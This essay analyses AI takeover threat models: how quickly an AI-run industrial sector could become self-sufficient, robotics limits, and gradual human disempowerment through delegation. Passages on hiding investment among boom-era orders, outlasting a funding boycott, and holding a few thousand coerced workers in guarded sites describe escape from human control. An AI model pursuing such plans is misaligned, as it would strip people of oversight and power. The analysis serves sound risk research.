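The United States puts about 13 percent of its GDP into physical capital, so Binder takes that as an upper limit on *f*. He finds that total output would double in about five years at that limit, and in about twelve years if *f* were 0.1 percent. The illustrative values *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3 come close to both results. For 13 percent, *T* = ln(14.8)/0.6, or 4.5 years. For 0.1 percent, *T* = ln(1,801)/0.6, or 12.5 years. Investing 130 times less makes the wait less than three times as long, because most of the growth comes from the sector itself.

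US GDP is roughly $30 trillion a year, so 0.1 percent of it is about $30 billion. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. A single unknown buyer spending $30 billion a year would probably attract attention, especially from machine builders, whose industry accounts for only about 1 percent of US output. But the same spending would be easy to overlook if it were spread across dozens of companies during an investment boom. Even people who noticed the orders might assume they came from another well-funded robotics company.

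The sector would also stay small for a long time. With the same illustrative values, it would produce about 1 percent as much as the ordinary economy after five years and 22 percent after ten, then match it two and a half years later. Anyone who waited for it to show up in national statistics would have little time left to react.

In the model, the sector's own reinvestment exceeds the money coming in from outside after about 14 months, so a later boycott would do little to stop its growth. If outsiders cut off all funding after two years, they would delay the doubling by only about seven months.

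That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the sector can reproduce itself from its first dollar. This is surely false at small sizes, because no one can buy a thousandth of a chip plant. After 14 months at the lower rate of investment, the sector would own about $50 billion of capital. One advanced chip plant can cost $20 billion or more, and a self-contained industry would also need mines, refineries, power stations and the companies that equip the chip plant. A small sector could still grow by selling what it made and buying what it lacked, but it would then depend throughout on human suppliers, who could refuse to trade with it. The minimum size at which an industry can supply itself is crucial to the length of the dependent phase, but neither this model nor the input-output tables give that size.

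### Chips, delays and customers

Leading-edge chips seem the least likely of an automated economy's inputs to keep up with demand. Their factories take years to build and adjust, they rely on lithography machines from a single company, and more money may not speed up such an intricate supply chain much. Chips are also part of a feedback loop that Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes, in which robots build more chip factories, the extra chips are used to train better AI systems, and those systems design better robots.

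In Binder's fastest-growing mix, data centres account for only 0.5 percent of output and all electronics for about 6 percent, which suggests that the economy could put far more effort into chips. If chip plants take longer to build than other factories, the planner can order more of them in advance. Robots might also be able to use older kinds of chips, which are easier to make.

However, an industry can be cheap and still be slow to expand. Binder's transition model has only 71 industries and groups chips with other electronics, so it could not reveal a shortage of the most advanced chips. Its data describe American production in 2017, while the best chips come from Taiwan. Binder also assumes that a server with eight processors could replace more than a hundred workers, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be about a hundred times too high or too low. If the brain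 does a hundred times more computing than he assumes, each server would replace about one worker, and the economy would need a hundred times as many chips. Another reason to look at chips separately is that each sector's payback time sets an upper limit on overall growth, as Binder notes in an excerpt from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*. A single slow industry could therefore hold back all the others, whether or not governments use chips as a means of control.

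Construction delays are easier to put into the model. Suppose that capital would grow at a rate *r* if new factories opened at once, but each one takes a time *L* to start work. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *r* e^(−*gL*).

With *r* at 0.79 and a delay *L* of six months, the growth rate *g* falls to 0.59, and the doubling time rises from 0.9 years to about 1.2. Binder's full model gives a similar result. With a two-year delay for buildings and six months for equipment, its growth rate falls to 0.46, which still doubles output every year and a half. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so a six-month delay is possible, though most factories take one to two years.

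When he gives each industry its own delay, including extra time for chip plants to start working properly, the growth rate changes little. But he assumes no regulatory delays and construction at the fastest speeds anyone has demonstrated. He also leaves out the years-long waiting lists for equipment such as turbines and transformers, because they reflect a backlog of orders rather than the time needed to make the equipment. Leaving them out is reasonable for an economy that has been growing fast for years, but an AI trying to buy its first power station would have to join the queue or pay someone for their place.

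Firms would also need time to adopt the technology. Binder calls a few years of this "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He is right when the aim is to predict the date of an industrial explosion, but a few more years could nearly double the length of the dependent phase, which on his figures might last only four or five years after full automation becomes possible.

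Economists raise a different objection, that nobody would buy all these goods. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes how automation could leave most people without money while those who had it already owned everything they wanted. Firms would then cut production and investment, and output could fall even though the economy could make more. Binder replies that demand would take a long time to run out, since giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output. But people who want houses may not be able to pay for them, which is the problem Imas describes.

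Competition is a better answer. Suppose two countries start equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second, and it could switch its factories to making weapons. Governments that fear each other might therefore keep building regardless of what consumers wanted. An AI that sought power for itself would not need customers once its factories supplied each other. Until then it would have to sell something people wanted, or persuade investors that it eventually would, so weak demand could prolong its dependence on people even if it did not limit growth afterwards.

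### Full automation as the starting point

All these calculations begin at the moment when machines could do every job. Davidson and Hadshar imagine capable robots that "drop from the sky tomorrow". Binder's models likewise start with AI systems that know how to run every industry and robots that work as well as people, though hardly any of the robots exist yet. The models estimate how long an AI would need to build up its industry from that point, but not when the point will come or how long an AI might already have been powerful by then. An AI that seized power ten years before that point would depend on people for those ten years as well.

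Binder argues that the starting point is realistic. An AI able to do every remote job would have mastered planning, spatial reasoning and real-time control, and he thinks it could use those skills to operate a machine. Past experience suggests that robots have mainly lacked a competent operator. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-pronged hooks.

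The examples support Binder on strength and precision but less well on independence, because people on site still had to set up the manipulators, repair them and handle whatever they could not reach. Binder also says that today's AI systems are not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He expects the last hard-to-automate tasks to cause only a limited delay, and people who predict decades of dependence dispute this point most.

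Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), reached a similar judgement about economic growth in general. It found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but concluded that high confidence was unwarranted, partly because of open questions about physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation. Binder's work has since made the physical bottlenecks seem less serious, but it assumes an answer to the question about automation. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* he accepts that economists who forecast slow growth may be right if full automation never happens, which he calls "a claim about technology rather than economics".

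## The view that people stay indispensable for decades

Binder's models start on the day when machines can do every job. Lee, who has written about driverless cars and delivery robots for years, expects that day to be a long way off. In the debate with Cotra, his median forecast for self-sufficient AI was 50 years away. He gave it less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never arriving. Cotra thought it would more likely than not arrive within ten years. Her original post had called five to ten years plausible.

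They disagree less about AI's intelligence than these numbers suggest. Lee would not be surprised if AI systems were clever enough within ten years, but he expects them to lack the bodies, spare parts and practical know-how.

### Hands, wear and repair

Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots have good enough hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking up a fragile object is hard because it requires exactly the right force. Collier mentioned an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers cannot collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch because they do not yet have sensors that could record what a hand feels. She also gave the usual reply, which is that a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared, just as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for the weaknesses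 of cameras.

Cotra thinks the robots' brains are the bigger problem. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, and she suspects the main reason they are not very useful is that nothing can control them well. Binder agrees and adds that a robot does not need fingers to use a tool, since engineers can mount the tool on its arm.

Lee also complains that robots aren't durable. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and cuts on its fingers heal. He thinks matching this may take a completely different technology, much as engineers can build an airliner but not a bird that lands on a branch. Cotra replied that AI might skip ordinary robots and develop biologically inspired machines first, but that would require the fast research that Yudkowsky and Soares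 expect.

How durable a robot has to be depends on its price. Binder's $30,000 robot would pay for itself in about six weeks if it worked around the clock, and would earn back its price more than eight times if it lasted a year. Lee's million-dollar prototype would have to work nonstop for nearly four years to pay for itself. Cheap robots could therefore be much less durable than people and still be worth building, as long as they could work almost nonstop.

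### What robots could do in late 2026

Recent tests give some evidence on whether robots are limited by their control software or their hardware. The robotics company XDOF had OpenAI's general-purpose language models control real two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6 percent of the time on average. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 percent, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model could tie a knot in a rope and also unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. The test was the same for both models, so the gain presumably came from better control, as Cotra would predict.

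The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models in simulation for *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model had five practice attempts at each of ten household and light industrial tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then tried each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

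GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra never failed at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with a single item of laundry in the washing machine. These failures fit Lee's worry about hands well. Still, the models' success rates differed widely even though they used the same simulated body, so part of the problem must be control.

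In a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, Google DeepMind tested its robot models in working car plants at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put them into sorted containers. One model kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96 percent success rate but notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line. 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive as saying that a few weeks of extra training had improved performance a lot and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line.

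A 96 percent success rate still leaves one failure in 25, and someone has to fix each one. Google DeepMind also advertises "human-level dexterity" with complex robot hands on its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page, but sorting brackets requires little dexterity.

Robots have improved quickly on many tests. The evaluation company Playground tracks five robot benchmarks. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. If the recent pace held for another year, the best system could finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark, in minutes and for about $12 each. A person paid $26 an hour would still cost less on any task they could finish in under about 28 minutes.

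Astra is also slow, having to pause for seconds before each movement, and it is far too large to run on board a robot (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Some roboticists Williams interviewed still think general models could replace specialised ones. Others expect robots to keep a small model on board for quick reactions and for when the connection drops. The benchmarks and the car-plant trial provide little evidence on Lee's other worry, how well robots hold up over years of use.

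### Delivery robots, driverless cars and normal technology

Lee once visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but that had not happened. He suspects that the robots needed more engineering to make them reliable and easy to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch did not make much money. He does not think they needed a technical breakthrough.

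Driverless cars took longer than expected for a different reason. About ten years before the debate, Waymo's software handled 99 percent of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. Waymo's cars now work, but the company still needs years to build enough of them and get approval from regulators. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines.

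Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate, as people do for solar panels and batteries, if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs follow a predictable curve once production takes off, but did not think anyone could predict when robots would become reliable. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids this year and double production annually. After ten years they would be making about 10 million a year and would have built about 20 million in total. Binder's figures suggest that 20 million robots could replace some 80 million workers, if the early ones were still working. This is close to Cotra's ten-year forecast and within Lee's range of 10 to 20 years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether today's humanoids count as the prototype.

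The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They argue that adoption usually takes decades because organisations have to change how they work, and are especially cautious where mistakes could hurt someone. If they are right, an AI might be able to run a power station long before people allow it to.

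A later talk published in their newsletter, *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends this framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. It also argues that no single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception for a discontinuity is especially important here because Cotra expects AI research to be the first sector to run without people.

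Binder thinks general-purpose AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, because employers would not have to redesign workplaces around them first. He points out that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. This is good evidence about software, but people could start using chatbots on devices they already owned, while robots have to be built, delivered and repaired.

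### The last few tasks

Lee does not expect factories to replace people with humanoids in most jobs, because a simpler machine can usually do most of the work more cheaply. For example, a robot arm bolted to the floor does not need legs if a person can set a box of parts beside it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire someone to do the rest, and then expand the operation, so people and robots would be complements for a long time.

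Cotra replied that machines would probably take over the remaining physical tasks at around the same time. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised programs. Models trained on a very broad range of material then learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. She thinks that training robots on a wide range of physical work could do the same for mining, construction and repairs, including jobs that weren't in the training.

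Binder has a different reply, which holds even if some tasks are hard to automate. If people must still do one task in 20, all the workers who did the other 19 can move to that one. Production could then grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and he thinks people would probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then. At one doubling a year, twentyfold growth takes a little over four years.

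This is a strong argument that the last tasks need not stop growth, but a weaker one about whether the economy would still depend on people. An economy 20 times larger than today's would still stop if the people doing the twentieth task left. The argument also assumes that workers can move to wherever the remaining tasks are and learn to do them, which may be hard if those tasks remain because they are unusual.

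Economists have a formal version of Lee's point. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), every task is essential. If *Yᵢ* is the output of task *i*, total output is

*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, so even if machines produced an infinite amount of every task but one, total output would only equal the output of the remaining task.

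They estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. Better machines for the old tasks would have helped much less, because people would still have been doing all the other tasks. The estimate relies on what they call a "heroic measurement", since they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated each year.

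They then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth speeds up to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They call these numbers preliminary. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who heard Jones present the work, notes that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent.

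Binder's twentyfold figure is consistent with the same formula. Suppose that people start out doing every task equally well. Machines then take over all but a share *h* of the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them, while all the workers move to the remaining share. Output rises by a factor of

*h*^(−1/(1−σ)).

If people keep half of the tasks, output can at most double when σ is close to zero and quadruple when σ is 0.5. If they keep one task in 20, the limits are 20-fold and 400-fold. Weak links therefore severely limit growth until machines do most tasks, and limit it much less after that. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between the two camps' forecasts largely to weak links. But Binder and the Stanford economists could agree on the formula and still disagree about how fast *h* will fall.

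Jones and Tonetti also model the economy that people want, while an AI seeking independence could do without much of it. Binder points out that industry could grow very fast even if people still worked as doctors, lawyers and babysitters. Machines would have to replace miners and the people who repair chip-making equipment, and automating those jobs could go faster or slower than the average.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links may bring forward the risks of AI even though they delay its benefits, because damage to one link can do great harm to the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman at programming could help someone hack the financial system even if robots still couldn't do physical tasks such as laundry.

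### Know-how in chip plants

Work that relies on tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down, may be some of the hardest for an AI to take over. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as the settings that a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Other industries have similar specialists.

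Cotra replied that companies could use reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, to train AI systems on this knowledge while the workers are still there. Alternatively, Cotra said, the AIs might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and work out the rest by experiment.

Companies will train AIs on the workers' knowledge only if they have enough incentive. Collier thought the incentive would be much stronger at TSMC than for lunch deliveries, but Lee was not sure. Automating a plant would save wages, but the plant might not produce chips much faster, and he suspected machines already did most of the routine work. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can easily supply, and attempts to build plants in the United States have run short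 of trained people. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, though he thought the real obstacle might be moving Taiwanese expertise to America.

The problem in Lee's thought experiment is most serious for an AI that loses its experts suddenly. An AI that worked beside them for ten years could learn the settings as each fault came up. Tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason for an AI to keep people around for a while, but a weaker reason to expect it to need them for 50 years. Distant suppliers are a bigger problem for Cotra's view, because a small firm that makes one obscure component may never find it worthwhile to train an AI to do its work. Her view would then depend on general-purpose robots that could do the work without special training.

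### How many people an AI would need

Cotra would like to track how far the number of people an AI needs falls over time. She guessed that the number is tens of millions today, and she thinks it matters a great deal whether an AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000.

An AI that needs tens of millions of people also needs much of the society around them. The workers have to eat, travel and see doctors, so the AI depends on the people who grow their food and run their hospitals. A catastrophe that killed most people would probably cause the AI's industry to collapse. An AI that tried to coerce so many workers would need them to keep obeying all over the world.

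An AI that needed only a few thousand people could gather them in a few guarded places, whether or not they were willing, and store enough food to last for years. It could then survive the loss of everyone else. Its dependence on people could therefore stop protecting the rest of humanity well before the AI became self-sufficient.

Cotra asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people, working under an AI's direction, could sustain an AI population many years before robots could do it alone. He agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way, though he thought it would take tens of millions of people and hoped they would not put up with it. He also agreed that this might become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, so his forecast of 50 years to self-sufficiency does not mean that people would stay in control for 50 years.

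Cotra was also imagining millions of robots, with people doing only the odd jobs. Lee still doubted that thousands of people would be enough, because the remaining jobs would be scattered all over the world and one group in one place could not do them all. He was unsure whether it would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people.

A rough calculation supports him. Covering one post around the clock takes four people working 42 hours a week. If AI's supply chain had 100,000 sites that each needed one person present at all times, it would need 400,000 people. A workforce of 1,000 could cover only 250 sites. To need only thousands of people, an AI would have to use far fewer sites or design its equipment so that a visiting crew could deal with most faults.

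The number of people an AI needs also depends on the size of its industry. Suppose that 20 million people sustain it today and that machines take over 19 tasks in 20. The same industry would then need only a million people. If it grew twentyfold, as Binder says it could, it would need 20 million again. An AI trying to expand might therefore keep needing a large workforce for years, even though it could survive with a much smaller one. Anyone tracking the headcount should ask how many people a minimal industry would need, as well as how many the AI employs.

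### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Both want to know how many humanoid robots factories are making and how well the robots work. Lee is especially interested in what they cost and how easily people can repair them. He thinks that very cheap, reliable humanoids could do most jobs even with poor hands, perhaps after engineers had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. If the number of such robots rose sharply, he would take it as a sign he was wrong.

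Cotra would also plot improvements in robot hands over time. She would ask whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, to learn whether engineers don't know how to build one or just can't do it cheaply. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect AI to take longer to become self-sufficient through robots. The results from late 2026 are far from stagnation, which favours her forecast on this point, but they have not settled the question of cost and repair that matters most to Lee.

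Cotra would also measure how much of the work at TSMC and in power production is already automated, then track how that share changes. Lee would be less impressed if specialised machines accounted for most of the increase. He treats humanoids as the early warning sign because an employer could use them to replace the person who feeds and repairs the other machines. If robotics advanced quickly but factories made few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra thinks specialised machines could account for much of the reduction in staff, though she accepts that the last jobs might require humanoids or something more exotic.

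## The view that institutions would hand over control without a seizure of power

Lee expects people to keep essential jobs for decades, but someone can do essential work for a company without a say in what it does. Several writers think people could lose control of firms, markets and governments while still working in them, even if no AI was plotting to take control. This passive loss of control would happen gradually through delegation, with no clear date on which it occurred.

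*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a series of small decisions, each of which seems sensible because it saves time or money. Once AI systems set the pace of business, everyone needs more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can take it out of markets or infrastructure without risking a collapse.

Delegating decisions to AI would not by itself be a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. A country could let AI systems draft its budget without losing control, as long as voters could have the systems changed or removed.

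### Two early accounts

In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) started from the fact that machine learning works best on goals people can measure. A company's profits are easier to measure than the value it provides to customers, and reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime. In his scenario, as AI systems got better at improving these measures, companies would make more of their profit by manipulating customers, and police forces would lower reported crime by suppressing complaints. Shareholders would still own the companies and might try to do good with the profits, but their advisers would mislead them about what they had achieved.

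For a while, people would fix such problems one at a time. Eventually the fixing would become too complicated for them, and they would need AI systems for that too, with measurable targets of their own. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He thought most people might never agree that things had gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer. He also described a more sudden ending, much like Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that many AI systems would turn at the same time, when society could no longer recover. Even that might happen without bloodshed if, for example, military leaders gave an order and found that nothing happened.

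In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people who had delegated their work to AI might be unable to take it back. With 100 billion AI "employees", almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI, and these AIs would not want people to take the work back.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which software that helps managers becomes good enough to replace them, and firms that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another because they can make deals faster. Other firms use robots to build almost anything from the materials these companies supply. Within a few years, this "production web" can run without any outside company and with hardly any human workers. It has grown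 by selling people cheap goods and is now close to self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

The low prices make the companies hard to challenge, because antitrust cases in the story depend on harm to consumers. Even the human board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or just placating them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and everyone relies on them. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines do not, including farmland, water and oxygen.

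Critch tells three versions of the story. In the first, companies automate managers before engineers, in the second they automate engineers first, and in the third banks automate themselves to keep up. All three end the same way because competition rewards companies that remove the slow humans, whichever company does it first. Critch calls this an agent-agnostic process, and it implies that shutting down one company would achieve little. The three versions explain the idea well but do not test it, because Critch wrote all three endings.

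### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. If AI can take over these roles, institutions will lose one of their main reasons to look after people, although laws, habits and goodwill may last for some time.

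Most people get their share of what the economy produces by earning wages. If companies replace workers with AI, those workers have less to spend, so producers have less reason to make what those workers want. The early effects could be hard to see. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that human workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents alone. Some people would earn more during that stage, and average wages could look healthy.

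Culture matters because it affects what people want and will tolerate. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes that disputes much of the theory, calls this a great point. If AI systems produce most media and can sustain a culture on their own, harmful ideas can survive without keeping people alive and productive. One such idea might be that people should give AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible.

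Kulveit and colleagues discuss how governments could come to rely on AI for tax revenue, security and law. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or help them start businesses. If machines do the policing, there are no officers who might refuse to act against a crowd. Politicians would still pass the laws, but AI systems might draft, interpret and implement them.

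A loss in one of these areas makes losses in the others harder to correct. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and people ask the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend more on the government, while it would need them less. The tax may never pass if the companies can fund lobbying against it and AI-made media has convinced many voters that human oversight is wasteful.

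Davidson asks why the same links would not protect people, who at first have the money and the votes and make up the audience. Rich human consumers could pay for media they liked and press governments to protect their wealth. The links between the three areas would strengthen whichever trend was already under way, so the outcome would depend on whether competition removed people from decisions faster than people used their remaining power to stay in them.

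*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving their social mechanisms underdeveloped. The criticism is fair, because it is easier to see why a government might stop needing taxpayers than how a particular parliament would lose control it was trying to keep.

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay that represents its author's views rather than the whole institute's, illustrates a more concrete mechanism with two investment firms that use equally good AI systems to choose trades. One firm has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, and the other does whatever the AI recommends. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns much more. The essay predicts the same outcome wherever AI gives good advice that people cannot understand. By the time the most powerful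 system became dangerous, it would already be running much of the economy because people would have connected it to everything useful.

Trading suits this argument unusually well, since speed is valuable and a bad trade soon shows up as a loss. In a power station, one serious mistake can cost more than years of checking, so the careful firm might do better. A regulator could also require every firm to check, which would remove the advantage of skipping the checks. Regulation would work less well between countries, because a government that fears its rivals may not want its companies to slow down.

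### States that live on oil revenue

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing many people. Binder points out that rulers with oil wells can ignore their citizens and often do, and he warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison. Drago and Laine named the wider problem in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Collins, in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, summarizes their argument as the claim that states and companies that don't need people won't care about them.

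The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on oil. He argues that the rich have always relied on other people's labour and skills, and that democratic institutions depend partly on this reliance. If AI and robots ended it, the rich would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. He presents this as an unlikely but extreme risk.

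*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) cites the public investment funds that Norway and Abu Dhabi built from oil revenue, and Singapore's similar model, as evidence that a capable state can turn concentrated profits into public wealth. Governments could do the same with AI by taking shares in data centres or charging royalties on scarce computing power. But Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, so its example mainly shows that good institutions can survive a windfall. Abu Dhabi has hereditary rulers, and its funds show that a state can make citizens rich without giving them much power. Full automation would also reduce a state's dependence on its people more than oil does, because even an oil state still needs many people to work and fight.

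The comparison gives more reason to think that most people would lose power than that AI would end up in charge, because oil revenue strengthens human rulers. Carvalho likewise expects a human elite to benefit, and thinks the urgent problem is who will control the people who control the AI.

### Would owners and voters stay in charge?

Davidson's main objection is that people own today's capital, so if wages disappear, all income will go to owners. They could have AI systems invest the money for them. If AIs were paid wages too, new copies would compete for the work until the pay barely covered the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent. Some people would lose nearly all their influence, but those who owned the companies or held office would gain it. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which every human loses power even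 though AI does what people want are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, makes the political part of the objection, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies for disempowerment are mostly political.

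In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge noted that landed aristocrats owned most of the capital before the Industrial Revolution and lost their dominance anyway. Fast growth creates new kinds of capital, mostly in new companies, and existing owners cannot buy a share of all of them. Managers also know far more about a business than its shareholders do, so owners could lose practical control before they lost their property.

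His argument about growth is simple arithmetic. If existing owners lose a fraction *ℓ* of the economy to newcomers in each round of growth, then after *n* rounds they hold

(1 − *ℓ*)^*n*.

If existing owners lose 1 percent of their share each round, it halves after 69 rounds, and if they lose 10 percent, it halves in fewer than seven. Millidge thinks they capture less than half of new value today, which would make the decline much faster.

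But the newcomers of the Industrial Revolution were people. For humanity's share to fall, AIs must be able to keep what they gain, and Davidson sees no reason why competition would push people to let them own capital. Taxes could also return some of it. If a government takes a fraction *t* of AI-held capital in each round and gives it to people, the human share settles at

*t* / (*t* + *ℓ*).

If the leak *ℓ* is 10 percent, a tax of 10 percent leaves people with half the economy, and a tax of 40 percent leaves them with four fifths. Ownership can therefore survive a large leak, but only if the government keeps collecting the tax and spends it on people.

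A reply under Davidson's post, apparently by Kulveit, focuses on this weakness. The state has to enforce both property rights and taxes, so the objection holds only if the state stays loyal to its citizens. Davidson answered that property already depends on the state today. Another commenter pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may be unable to afford food.

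According to the same reply, formal power may not mean much. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how it is spent. An AI working for a ministry might serve the ministry's interests rather than the minister's. A critic in the comments objected that it took rebellions and beheadings to strip kings of their power. Davidson asked why officials would not see the problem coming and change the AI's goals. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks their leaders could agree to stop, especially with truthful AI systems to advise them.

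He then tried to argue the opposite case and found it more convincing than he expected. In his story, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers who prefer flattery to bad news. Truthful AI systems become unpopular, and leaders come to believe the same comforting things as everyone else.

If AI systems do what their owners want, the objection is strong against the claim that every human would lose power. It offers much less reassurance to people who own little. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell cites Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, partly because they could hire better managers. If large fortunes keep growing faster than small ones, most people may own hardly any capital, even if humans still own it. Millidge is more hopeful about politics. He expects people's political power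 to outlast their economic power, and thinks they could live better than they do now for decades or longer while their share shrinks.

### Evidence that would tell the two apart

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence separately in the economy, culture and the state. But many of the obvious measures would not settle the dispute, because both sides expect wages to fall as a share of income and AI to make more decisions. A fall in the share of output that people consume would also be ambiguous. People consume almost nothing in Binder's fastest-growing economy, but the owners might have chosen to reinvest and could change their minds later.

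A better test is whether people with formal power can still get their way when it costs companies money. One case is whether a company carries out a policy that its shareholders voted for even though it lowers profits, and whether the company then survives. Another is whether AI companies pay a tax that a parliament imposes or avoid it by relabeling their profits as running costs. Repeated failures would support Kulveit's view. If such decisions succeeded but only a few hundred people could make them, that would support Davidson's prediction of concentrated power.

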